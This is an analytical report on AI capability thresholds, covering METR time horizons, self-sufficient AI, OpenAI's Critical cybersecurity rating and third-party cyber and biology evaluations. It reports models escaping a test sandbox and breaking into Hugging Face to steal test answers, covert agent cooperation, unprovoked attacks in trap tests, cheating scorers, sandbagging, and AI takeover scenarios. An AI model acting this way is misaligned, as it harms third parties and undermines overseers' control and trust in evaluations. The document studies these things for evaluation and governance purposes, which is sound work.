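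OpenAI's research agents probably belong at A.3. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to research, which findings to follow up, and whether to expand, halt or release a system. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher, which would also work under human supervision. It could be far more capable than the intern without being any more autonomous on this scale.

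### How METR computes a time horizon

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring the complexity of an agent's goals by how long comparable tasks take people. METR's time horizon does roughly this. It combines the two kinds of definition, because the system has to produce a working result but task length is measured in human time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR determines the length of a task. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

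The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Staff check the runs for cheating, since an agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts the probability of success from the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

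P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task, H is the 50% time horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit chooses the H and k that best match the agent's successes and failures. Suppose that Heron's results give H = 4 hours and k = 0.79.

| Task length for a skilled person | Heron's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 75% |
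| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% |

Heron's horizon is much shorter if its users need it to be reliable. Its 80% horizon is about 42 minutes, and its 99% horizon is about 44 seconds. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, which would require many more very short tasks and would be very sensitive to a few broken tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could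 do them in an hour.

The people in METR's comparison are also new to each task. METR likens a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### How long the horizons are, and where the tasks run out

Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) describes how quickly AI time horizons were growing. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the exact figure literally, because METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to test the models.

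To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. If the agent completes almost everything, the curve of success rate against task length could fall to 50% almost anywhere beyond the longest task. In its January revision of the task set, METR (2026) also had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

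METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 November and added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier figures fairly well, since seven months at that rate from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February gives about 46 hours.

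The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different assumptions about the human times. METR uses times only from people who finish a task, and taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 or 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models alike doesn't change how fast they improve. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias the analysis couldn't rule out.

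A 2.3-fold error is awkward but tolerable for a rule that takes effect at a given horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the error would make the rule start about four months early or late.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A scale with one level for every tenfold increase would have very uneven steps.

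Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (2025) found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, though they were growing at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was growing more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

Even within AI research, progress depends on whether a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports similarly uneven internal figures from OpenAI. Agents succeeded at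 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data of this kind from OpenAI and Google discredit the whole trend. Using an index of benchmark scores, he estimated that the leading 80% horizon on METR's scale was 26.7 hours at the start of September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

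Naam is right that we shouldn't use METR's numbers to estimate performance at real jobs, and METR warns against this too. But the 80% figure probably exaggerates the gap between the two. On Heron's curve, a system that succeeds 80% of the time at 12 minutes would succeed about 32% of the time at three hours, well below OpenAI's 46%. If the two OpenAI figures describe similar models, task length explains much less of the failure in real work than in METR's tasks. Some real tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam addresses. If one request in five is too vague for anyone to complete, no system can reach 80% at any length.

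### Three meanings of self-maintenance

A system that can handle week-long tasks could still depend on people to keep it running. Self-maintenance can mean keeping a process running (for example, by recovering after a crash), obtaining the computing resources to continue, or repairing and replacing physical equipment such as chips, cooling pumps and power lines.

Suppose Heron costs $3,000 a month to run and earns $4,000 a month preparing tax returns. It can pay for its own servers indefinitely, but it still depends on technicians at the data centre to replace failed parts and engineers at the power company to keep the electricity on. If 5% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone within 14 years, though the power would almost certainly fail long before that.

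Published replication evaluations mostly concern software and computing resources. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tested five models on 20 groups of tasks. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the groups and on the hardest versions of 9. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves, though they could do many parts of the process and were improving quickly. The models had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably for long periods.

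Those results are from spring 2025 and probably understate what current models can do, because models have become much better at long tasks since then. They also don't show whether a model could repair a power station.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a definition that requires all three kinds of self-maintenance. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots, factories and power supply, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

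The AI systems would first have to keep the power on and the buildings standing, using robots to maintain and eventually replace the equipment. They might make more copies of themselves for a while by running more efficiently on the same chips, but those efficiency gains would run out. To keep growing, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and build data centres and new power sources. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own industry and protect themselves against disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to take new science, well beyond what humans know. She wrote that AI systems "clearly don't possess" these abilities today.

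Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had suggested something similar in 2025 as a working definition of AGI. An AI would count as AGI if it could carry on civilisation by itself after all humans disappeared and it was loaded into robot bodies. Cotra's version doesn't supply these robots and counts only the machines that already exist.

Two countries could have identical AI systems, but with robots running the mines and power stations in one and people running them in the other because the unions insisted on it. Under Buterin's definition, either both countries have AGI or neither does. Under Cotra's, the AI population might be self-sufficient only in the first country, because in the second the power could fail before the AI systems had built enough robots. Cotra allows that they might find a creative way round this.

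Her milestone therefore depends partly on the economy. She considers this "a feature rather than a bug", because she expects AI companies, chip factories and equipment makers to automate quickly once AI can do the work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a delay of decades could agree with her about what AI will be able to do but disagree about when the milestone will arrive, and her definition makes that disagreement clear. The definition is nearly useless for comparing two models, however, because it doesn't assign levels to individual models.

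Cotra chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI population that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. Cotra warns against waiting until AI is self-sufficient to take precautions. Before then, AI systems could manipulate or coerce people into building what they need, or hold power while still depending on people for physical work.

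The threshold is also blurry. Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the research, many robots are at work, and people still do a few jobs. Nobody would know whether those people were essential, and the only conclusive test would be to remove everyone.

### Hardware design

AI systems can contribute to their own hardware by improving part of a chip, designing a whole chip, or running the supply chain that makes it. Only the last would make AI independent of humans, though people sometimes describe all three as AI "building its own chips".

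There is good evidence that AI can improve parts of chips. Genewein and colleagues list optimised circuits for production chips among recent results, citing a 2025 paper by Novikov and colleagues on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. People chose the problems and wrote automatic tests, AlphaEvolve's language models proposed changes to a program or circuit, and the tests identified the changes that helped. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, and human chip designers checked the result. The achievement was modest, because software used later in the design process also found the saving. AlphaEvolve's measured gains were larger for software that runs on existing chips. It made a key routine for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

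AI agents began producing whole chip designs more recently, and these designs are much simpler than the chips that run AI. In 2026 the start-up Verkor reported in *Design Conductor* that its agent had turned a 219-word specification into a finished layout for a small processor in 12 hours. The processor ran at 1.48 GHz in simulation. People wrote the specification and supplied the design software. The layout was for a research version of a manufacturing process, which no factory offers, so it couldn't go straight into production. An AI chip also has many more parts than a processor core, including fast connections to memory and to other chips.

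People, not AI systems, operate and maintain the whole supply chain from the quartz mine to the finished data centre, using a great deal of automated machinery.

Better chip design would speed up AI progress less than better algorithms would, at least on recent trends. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together, these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3). If AI doubled the pace of hardware improvement, fitting two years' progress into one, the increase would be about 17-fold (1.5² × 2.5 × 3). If it doubled the pace of algorithmic improvement instead, the increase would be about 34-fold (1.5 × 2.5 × 3²). New chips also take time to manufacture, while a better algorithm can be in use the same week.

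### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

AI abilities such as chip design can make people more productive without replacing them. A later post in Planned Obsolescence separates these effects with three milestones for any sector of the economy. Each depends on what would happen to the sector's output if all the humans in it stopped working.

- **Adequacy:** machines alone produce something, however little. Removing the humans costs less than 100% of output.
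- **Parity:** removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the humans.
- **Supremacy:** removing the humans would increase output.

Farming shows why the first milestone is harder than it sounds. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines. But without people, the machines would stand idle and yields would fall by 100%, so the machines are still not adequate, however productive they are. Chess is at the other extreme, because a human can help a chess program only by deferring to it on every move. The human is therefore a waste of money for anyone who wants to win the most games per dollar.

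The figures in the next table are invented. They show monthly progress in AI research at five stages, in arbitrary units.

| Stage | People and AI | AI alone | People alone | Effect of removing people | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 50 | −100% | None |
| 2 | 120 | 3 | 50 | −97.5% | Adequacy |
| 3 | 250 | 70 | 50 | −72% | Parity |
| 4 | 400 | 320 | 50 | −20% | Beyond parity |
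| 5 | 900 | 950 | 50 | +6% | Supremacy |

At stage 1, AI doubles the pace of research, but research would stop without people. A twofold acceleration like the one METR estimated at Anthropic could therefore come from AI that can't do any research alone. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI's part in the research. METR estimated how much slower research would be without AI, but applying Cotra's milestones also requires knowing what AI would do without the researchers.

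At stage 3, people are still better than AI at many parts of the work, and losing them would cut output by 72%. AI has reached parity only in the sense that losing it would cut output more, by 80%, so "human-level AI" would be a misleading name for parity. Stage 4 meets the definition of full automation that Cotra used in an earlier post, in which dismissing the leading company's whole technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%.

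In that post on the three milestones, Cotra judged that AI research had not yet reached adequacy. She thought that if large teams of agents replaced all the researchers, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wouldn't have been astonished to learn that AI had already reached adequacy. In November, after METR's report, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That claim is about how much AI adds to human research, so it doesn't show that AI has reached adequacy.

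Adequacy is hard to observe because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could only just keep it going. The result would also depend on how long the trial lasted. Agents might finish a week of experiments that people had already planned, then achieve nothing for the next year. A usable definition would have to specify a period and a minimum output.

The other sector Cotra considers is AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, factory equipment, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. AI hasn't reached adequacy in this sector, since production would stop without people.

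Machines can reach adequacy in production without being self-sufficient. Suppose there are a million AI chips when humans disappear, 7% of them wear out each year, and the machines can make 5,000 new ones a year. Production has reached adequacy, because it is above zero. But 70,000 chips fail in the first year, and the stock shrinks toward about 71,000 chips (5,000 / 0.07), the level at which losses match production. The AI population could grow for a time by using its chips more efficiently, but to keep growing it would eventually need to make chips faster than they wear out.

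The highest level is supremacy in AI production. Cotra thinks it would imply supremacy in practically any physical contest with a measurable result, such as mining ore or launching a rocket, because production requires so many skills. By then, she argues, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they tried.

### Whether the abilities form a ladder

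Within one sector, AI has to reach the milestones in order. It can't reach parity before adequacy, because without adequacy, removing people causes a 100% loss, and no loss can be greater. If AI produces more alone than with people, it also produces more than people do alone, as long as having AI doesn't make people less productive.

Sectors and abilities don't have to advance in a fixed order. In 1988 a computer worm that couldn't plan copied itself to thousands of machines, so a crude kind of self-replication came decades before useful autonomous agents. AlphaEvolve improved a chip circuit although it couldn't pay for a server. A heavily automated supply chain could in principle keep making an old chip by itself, even if it couldn't design a new one or do AI research.

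Cotra expects research to come first in practice. She thinks that as AI systems take over research, they will produce successors that learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots, run mines and make semiconductors. Reaching the production milestones would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control, which she expects to take a few more years.

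This is plausible for skills that AI can learn from data or simulation. It is less convincing for factories and power stations, where each attempt can take months and a mistake can destroy the equipment. Results on METR's judgment tasks also suggest that AI research could stall at choosing what to work on while robots keep improving at well-defined physical jobs. Production could then get ahead of research in some parts of the supply chain.

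Full self-sufficiency depends on autonomy and hardware design. Systems that had to survive for centuries would need to act alone for very long periods and to design new hardware once the materials for the old designs ran short. But a system could be excellent at both and still not be self-sufficient, because people might never give it the mines and power stations it would need.

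## How can anyone tell that a functional threshold has been crossed?

The only conclusive test of Cotra's self-sufficient AI would be to remove every human. Most functional thresholds are less extreme, but evaluators can rarely test those directly either. Breaking into a working hospital's network is a crime and could kill patients. Proving that a model can help make a new pathogen could require making one. OpenAI's condition for self-improvement is a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months, so it takes that long to confirm. Evaluators therefore use indirect tests, such as practice networks, exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks, and infer from the results what the system could do in the real world.

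OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two kinds of indicator. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. "Deep dives" are slower and include attempts by human experts, laboratory studies and tests by outsiders. The company's Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a deep dive.

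### Ruling in and ruling out

Ruling a capability in means showing that a system has it, and ruling it out means showing that the system lacks it. In many real cases, the developer hasn't shown that the system has the capability but can't rule it out either.

A success is usually better evidence than a failure. If Heron, the imaginary system from earlier, takes over a realistic practice network, then it can do so, unless it cheated or the network was easier than it looked. If Heron fails, it may still succeed on the next attempt. When a system succeeds in a fraction p of independent attempts, the chance that n attempts all fail is

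(1 − p)ⁿ

Heron's 5% success rate gave an attacker with fifty attempts a 92% chance of breaking in. But a tester who makes ten attempts will see only failures 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the tester initially thought success rates of 5% and zero were equally likely, then after ten failures they should still think there is a 37% chance that the rate is 5%. It would take 59 attempts to bring the risk of missing a 5% success rate below 5%, and 299 to do the same for a 1% success rate.

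Even those numbers hold only if the testers got the best performance out of Heron, a task evaluators call elicitation. If Heron's safety training makes it refuse every request, a thousand failures are no evidence that it lacks the ability. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for a version of the model that almost never refuses, the most capable settings, and the best harness available. OpenAI still treats any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to use the same model.

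### The July break-in

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a pair of its models had broken out of a locked-down test environment. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and the other was a stronger model that it had not released. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards so that the test would show their full abilities.

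Critics asked whether the models had already met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Either of two conditions is enough:

- With suitable tools and no human help, the model can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them, covering "all severity levels".
- The model can devise and carry out novel attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

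"Hardened" means well protected. At Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, thought the models had reached the threshold on "a plain reading" of the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, read it the same way. But Johnson acknowledged a loophole. The flaws the models used might not cover "all severity levels", and a demonstration might need to include the most serious kind, which gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

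That loophole affects only the first condition, which one incident couldn't have satisfied anyway because it requires success against "many" systems. The critics had a strong case under the second condition, which mentions neither severity levels nor a number of targets. The models had a general goal, chose their own target and route, and broke into a real company. OpenAI could still have argued that Hugging Face wasn't a hardened target or that the strategy wasn't novel, since the framework defines neither word. It could also have noted that the threshold refers to "a model", whereas *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes several agents communicating and collaborating.

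OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models met the threshold. It promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model rated High in cybersecurity. Critics accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that the framework required at High. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act independently for long periods, and that Codex had not been shown to do this. Johnson pointed out that the models in the July incident had operated on their own for days.

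### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the July break-in. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI also said it had rated Sol and other earlier models High, but it didn't explain how the break-in fitted that rating.

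OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work for risky actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk.

By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and many other jobs involving Astra were still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. Staff who received a top-priority alert had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Despite these restrictions, some training of Astra continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first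 in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work and "neither is stopping".

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on these too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it took over a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

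The promised halt never clearly took effect. On 7 August, OpenAI had not yet determined that Astra was Critical. It restarted the large training run four days before making that determination on 1 September, and by then it judged its safeguards good enough for release. The framework requires only that OpenAI have "specified" adequate safeguards before it resumes development, which is a weak condition if a written plan is enough. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it made the decision on Astra under the old version.

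Another outside tester, the security company Irregular, reported more mixed results. It worked with OpenAI on the evaluation and gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and devices, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and a mobile device. But neither model solved a challenge in the top difficulty class, and Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The difficulty classes were only predictions. Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges but only 30% of the "medium" ones, so people can't reliably judge which challenges the model will find difficult.

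### The UK institute's network test

On 1 December, three months after OpenAI's decision, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published better evidence on the second condition in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find.

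The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI told them only the objective. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of twelve would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%. The typical GPT-6.2 run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

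Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions that limit what the result shows:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines but no people or AI responding to an attack.
- AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services.
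- A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

Switching off the safeguards was right for a test of capability, but the result doesn't describe what an ordinary customer can do with the product. The lack of defenders is more serious, because security staff would have had 15 hours to notice a typical attack. Because of the setup error, the test didn't establish whether the models could have got in from the intended starting point. AISI also thinks a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results.

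A lower token limit alone could have reversed the finding. The typical GPT-6.2 run used 73.1 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When AISI estimated in February how long a cyber task models could complete, it limited them to 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Even the fastest run on Zero Energy cost about $50, so it probably used around 20 million tokens if cost rises in line with tokens. Under the February limit, GPT-6.2 would probably have failed every time and looked no better than Sol.

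Failing a test also doesn't show that a model is harmless. Sol never solved Zero Energy, but it was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face's real systems in July. The other, unreleased model may have done the difficult parts, or Zero Energy may be harder to break into than some real companies.

### The evidence and the wording

| Part of the threshold | Evidence that Astra models meet it | Remaining doubt |
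|---|---|---|
| **First condition** | | |
| Working exploits for unknown flaws | OpenAI and Irregular both found them | Little |
| "All severity levels" | Full control of an operating system, in OpenAI's tests | The framework doesn't list the levels |
| "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | A hardened browser and operating system; several widely used products | "Many" has no number; Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets |
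| No human intervention | Irregular set only an objective | Experts led the sessions that produced OpenAI's strongest results, and OpenAI doesn't specify how much they helped |
| **Second condition** | | |
| Novel strategies, from start to finish | Success in all 23 completed runs on Zero Energy, with newly devised techniques | The setup error may have removed the first stage |
| Hardened targets | Zero Energy follows many good security practices | Nobody was defending it, and one protection was off |
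| Only a high-level goal | AISI gave an objective and no guidance | The objective was narrow and precise |

Either condition is enough, and the second now has better support than the first. Constantin reports that AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. That seems right if "hardened" has its ordinary meaning. Someone who thinks a hardened target must have people defending it could still disagree, and no test can resolve that disagreement until OpenAI defines the word.

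### A controlled trial in biology

AISI measured what the models could do alone, not how much they could help a human attacker. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is mainly about that kind of help, specifically for novices making known threats. Testers can measure it with a randomised controlled trial, in which they randomly choose which participants get the AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. About half could use language models and the internet, while the others could use only the internet.

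| Result | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the main sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The first is a difference of four people against five, so it is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial could not rule out a doubling.

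Language models did well on written biology tests at the time, so those tests would have been a poor guide to what novices could achieve at the bench. The trial tests something much closer to what the threshold describes, because it includes the people, the equipment and a comparison with what they could do without AI. It has its own elicitation problem, since a novice may not know what to ask. It also took a whole summer, and developers have since replaced the models it tested several times. Finally, the control group had the internet of 2025, whereas OpenAI's threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

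### Tests that run out and models that notice

An indicator is saturated when the best systems score too highly on it to be distinguished. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. By November, models were beating the far harder Zero Energy in every completed run the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

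Even when a model saturates a test, it is still unclear whether the model has crossed the threshold. A perfect score on Zero Energy can't show whether the model would also have beaten a team of defenders, or whether the next model is slightly better or ten times better. Testers then have to rely on expert judgment when the decision matters most.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's framework calls deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", and its remedy is either to test in a way that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Sandbagging matters little for Astra's cyber rating, because hidden ability would only strengthen the case for Critical, but it matters much more for a model that scores just below a threshold.

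Good results on tests of what a model tends to do can be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. After the July break-in, OpenAI set traps to check whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when its assigned task was too hard. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes this to better training, but a model that recognised the traps would have scored the same. In simulations by AISI, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two tests measured different behaviour, so both results could be correct, but OpenAI's result is not enough to show that Astra stays within its limits.

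### Who decides, and what might help

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, chose most of the early tests, and decided when Astra had met the threshold. Under the framework, it brings in outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants them and they are available. In July, OpenAI plainly had an interest in reading the threshold narrowly, because a Critical rating would have obliged it to halt development. By September its incentives were more mixed, because the rating had delayed Astra but also advertised how powerful the model was.

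OpenAI has called on governments to strengthen public bodies that test models before release, and to support independent assessments. These bodies depend on developers for access to unreleased models and to versions without safeguards. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, but published its report about two weeks after the model's launch. Outside evaluation isn't always open to scrutiny either. Hiscott and colleagues reported that the White House announced its own framework for evaluating advanced AI in August, but decided not to publish it.

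Better tests would also help. AISI could add active defenders to its networks, and developers could keep writing questions too recent to be in the training data, as OpenAI did. AISI has released a tool that puts more computing power into tests whose results are still uncertain and stops the others early. But Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first Astra model AISI tried defeated it. More realistic tests also carry more risk. The July break-in began as a test, and AISI has reported that an agent took unauthorised actions during one of its own routine cyber evaluations. In October, AISI described how it had tightened its security and what work remained.

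Developers can act before the evidence is complete, as OpenAI did on 7 August. This protects against weak tests, but it gets harder to sustain as indicators saturate. If no test can rule a capability out, every new model gets the same cautious label, including models that lack the capability, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to stop treating the label as a reason to slow down.

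OpenAI could have avoided some of the July dispute without any new test by publishing in advance what it meant by "hardened" and "many", and which real incidents would count. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that if the break-in didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works". Too much detail would let developers train models to stay just below the threshold, but a definition of "hardened" would reveal little they could use for that.

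## Does general ability predict what a system can do in practice?

Tests such as Zero Energy are slow to build, and each measures only one ability. If a general ability score could predict their results, evaluators could skip many of them, and one scale based on comparison with people could replace dozens of functional thresholds. General scores predict performance well when the systems differ widely in ability and the job resembles the tests used to calculate the score. They are much worse at predicting which of two leading models will do a particular job better, or when a model will cross a given threshold.

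### "Human-level" as a proxy

Critics of "human-level" as a safety milestone argue that it is only a proxy for what matters, which is whether AI can speed up research, seize power or replace workers. They argue that AI rarely has to match people at everything to do any of these. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, a forum post, asks whether a dangerous AI would have to be a great composer. An AI's lack of an ability, such as composing, is reassuring only if the harm depends on that ability.

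Heron, the imaginary system from earlier, could break into a hospital network while its social cognition was still below the human median. AI abilities improve at different rates, so by the time a system gains the last skill an attack requires, it may have been superhuman for years at the first skill it gained. On this argument, general ability becomes a worse proxy for what a system can do in practice as systems approach the thresholds that matter.

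Matching people may not be enough either. An AI equivalent to one human researcher would speed up research only as much as hiring another researcher. A dramatic acceleration would have to come from advantages that people lack, such as being cheap to run and easy to copy. The forum post also says that there is nothing special about the median person, and that outsmarting half of humanity is unlikely to bring a sudden jump in risk. A commenter defended the term as useful shorthand for hypothetical systems that are neither obviously below nor obviously above people, but conceded that such systems may never exist.

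### Replacing one strength with another

Machines can also reach the same result as humans with different skills. When chess programs first beat the world's best players, the players probably still had better intuition about positions, but the programs searched far more moves. Go programs beat the best humans despite a weakness in handling stones arranged in a loop, which intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. A list of the skills needed to beat a Go champion would probably have included handling such loops, but the programs won without that skill.

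Research might work the same way. Suppose a good scientist runs ten experiments a month and one in five gives a useful result, for a total of two. Heron's judgment is ten times worse, so only one in fifty of its experiments gives a useful result, but it runs 200 a month and gets four. A test of research judgment would place Heron far below the scientist, even though Heron produces twice as many useful results.

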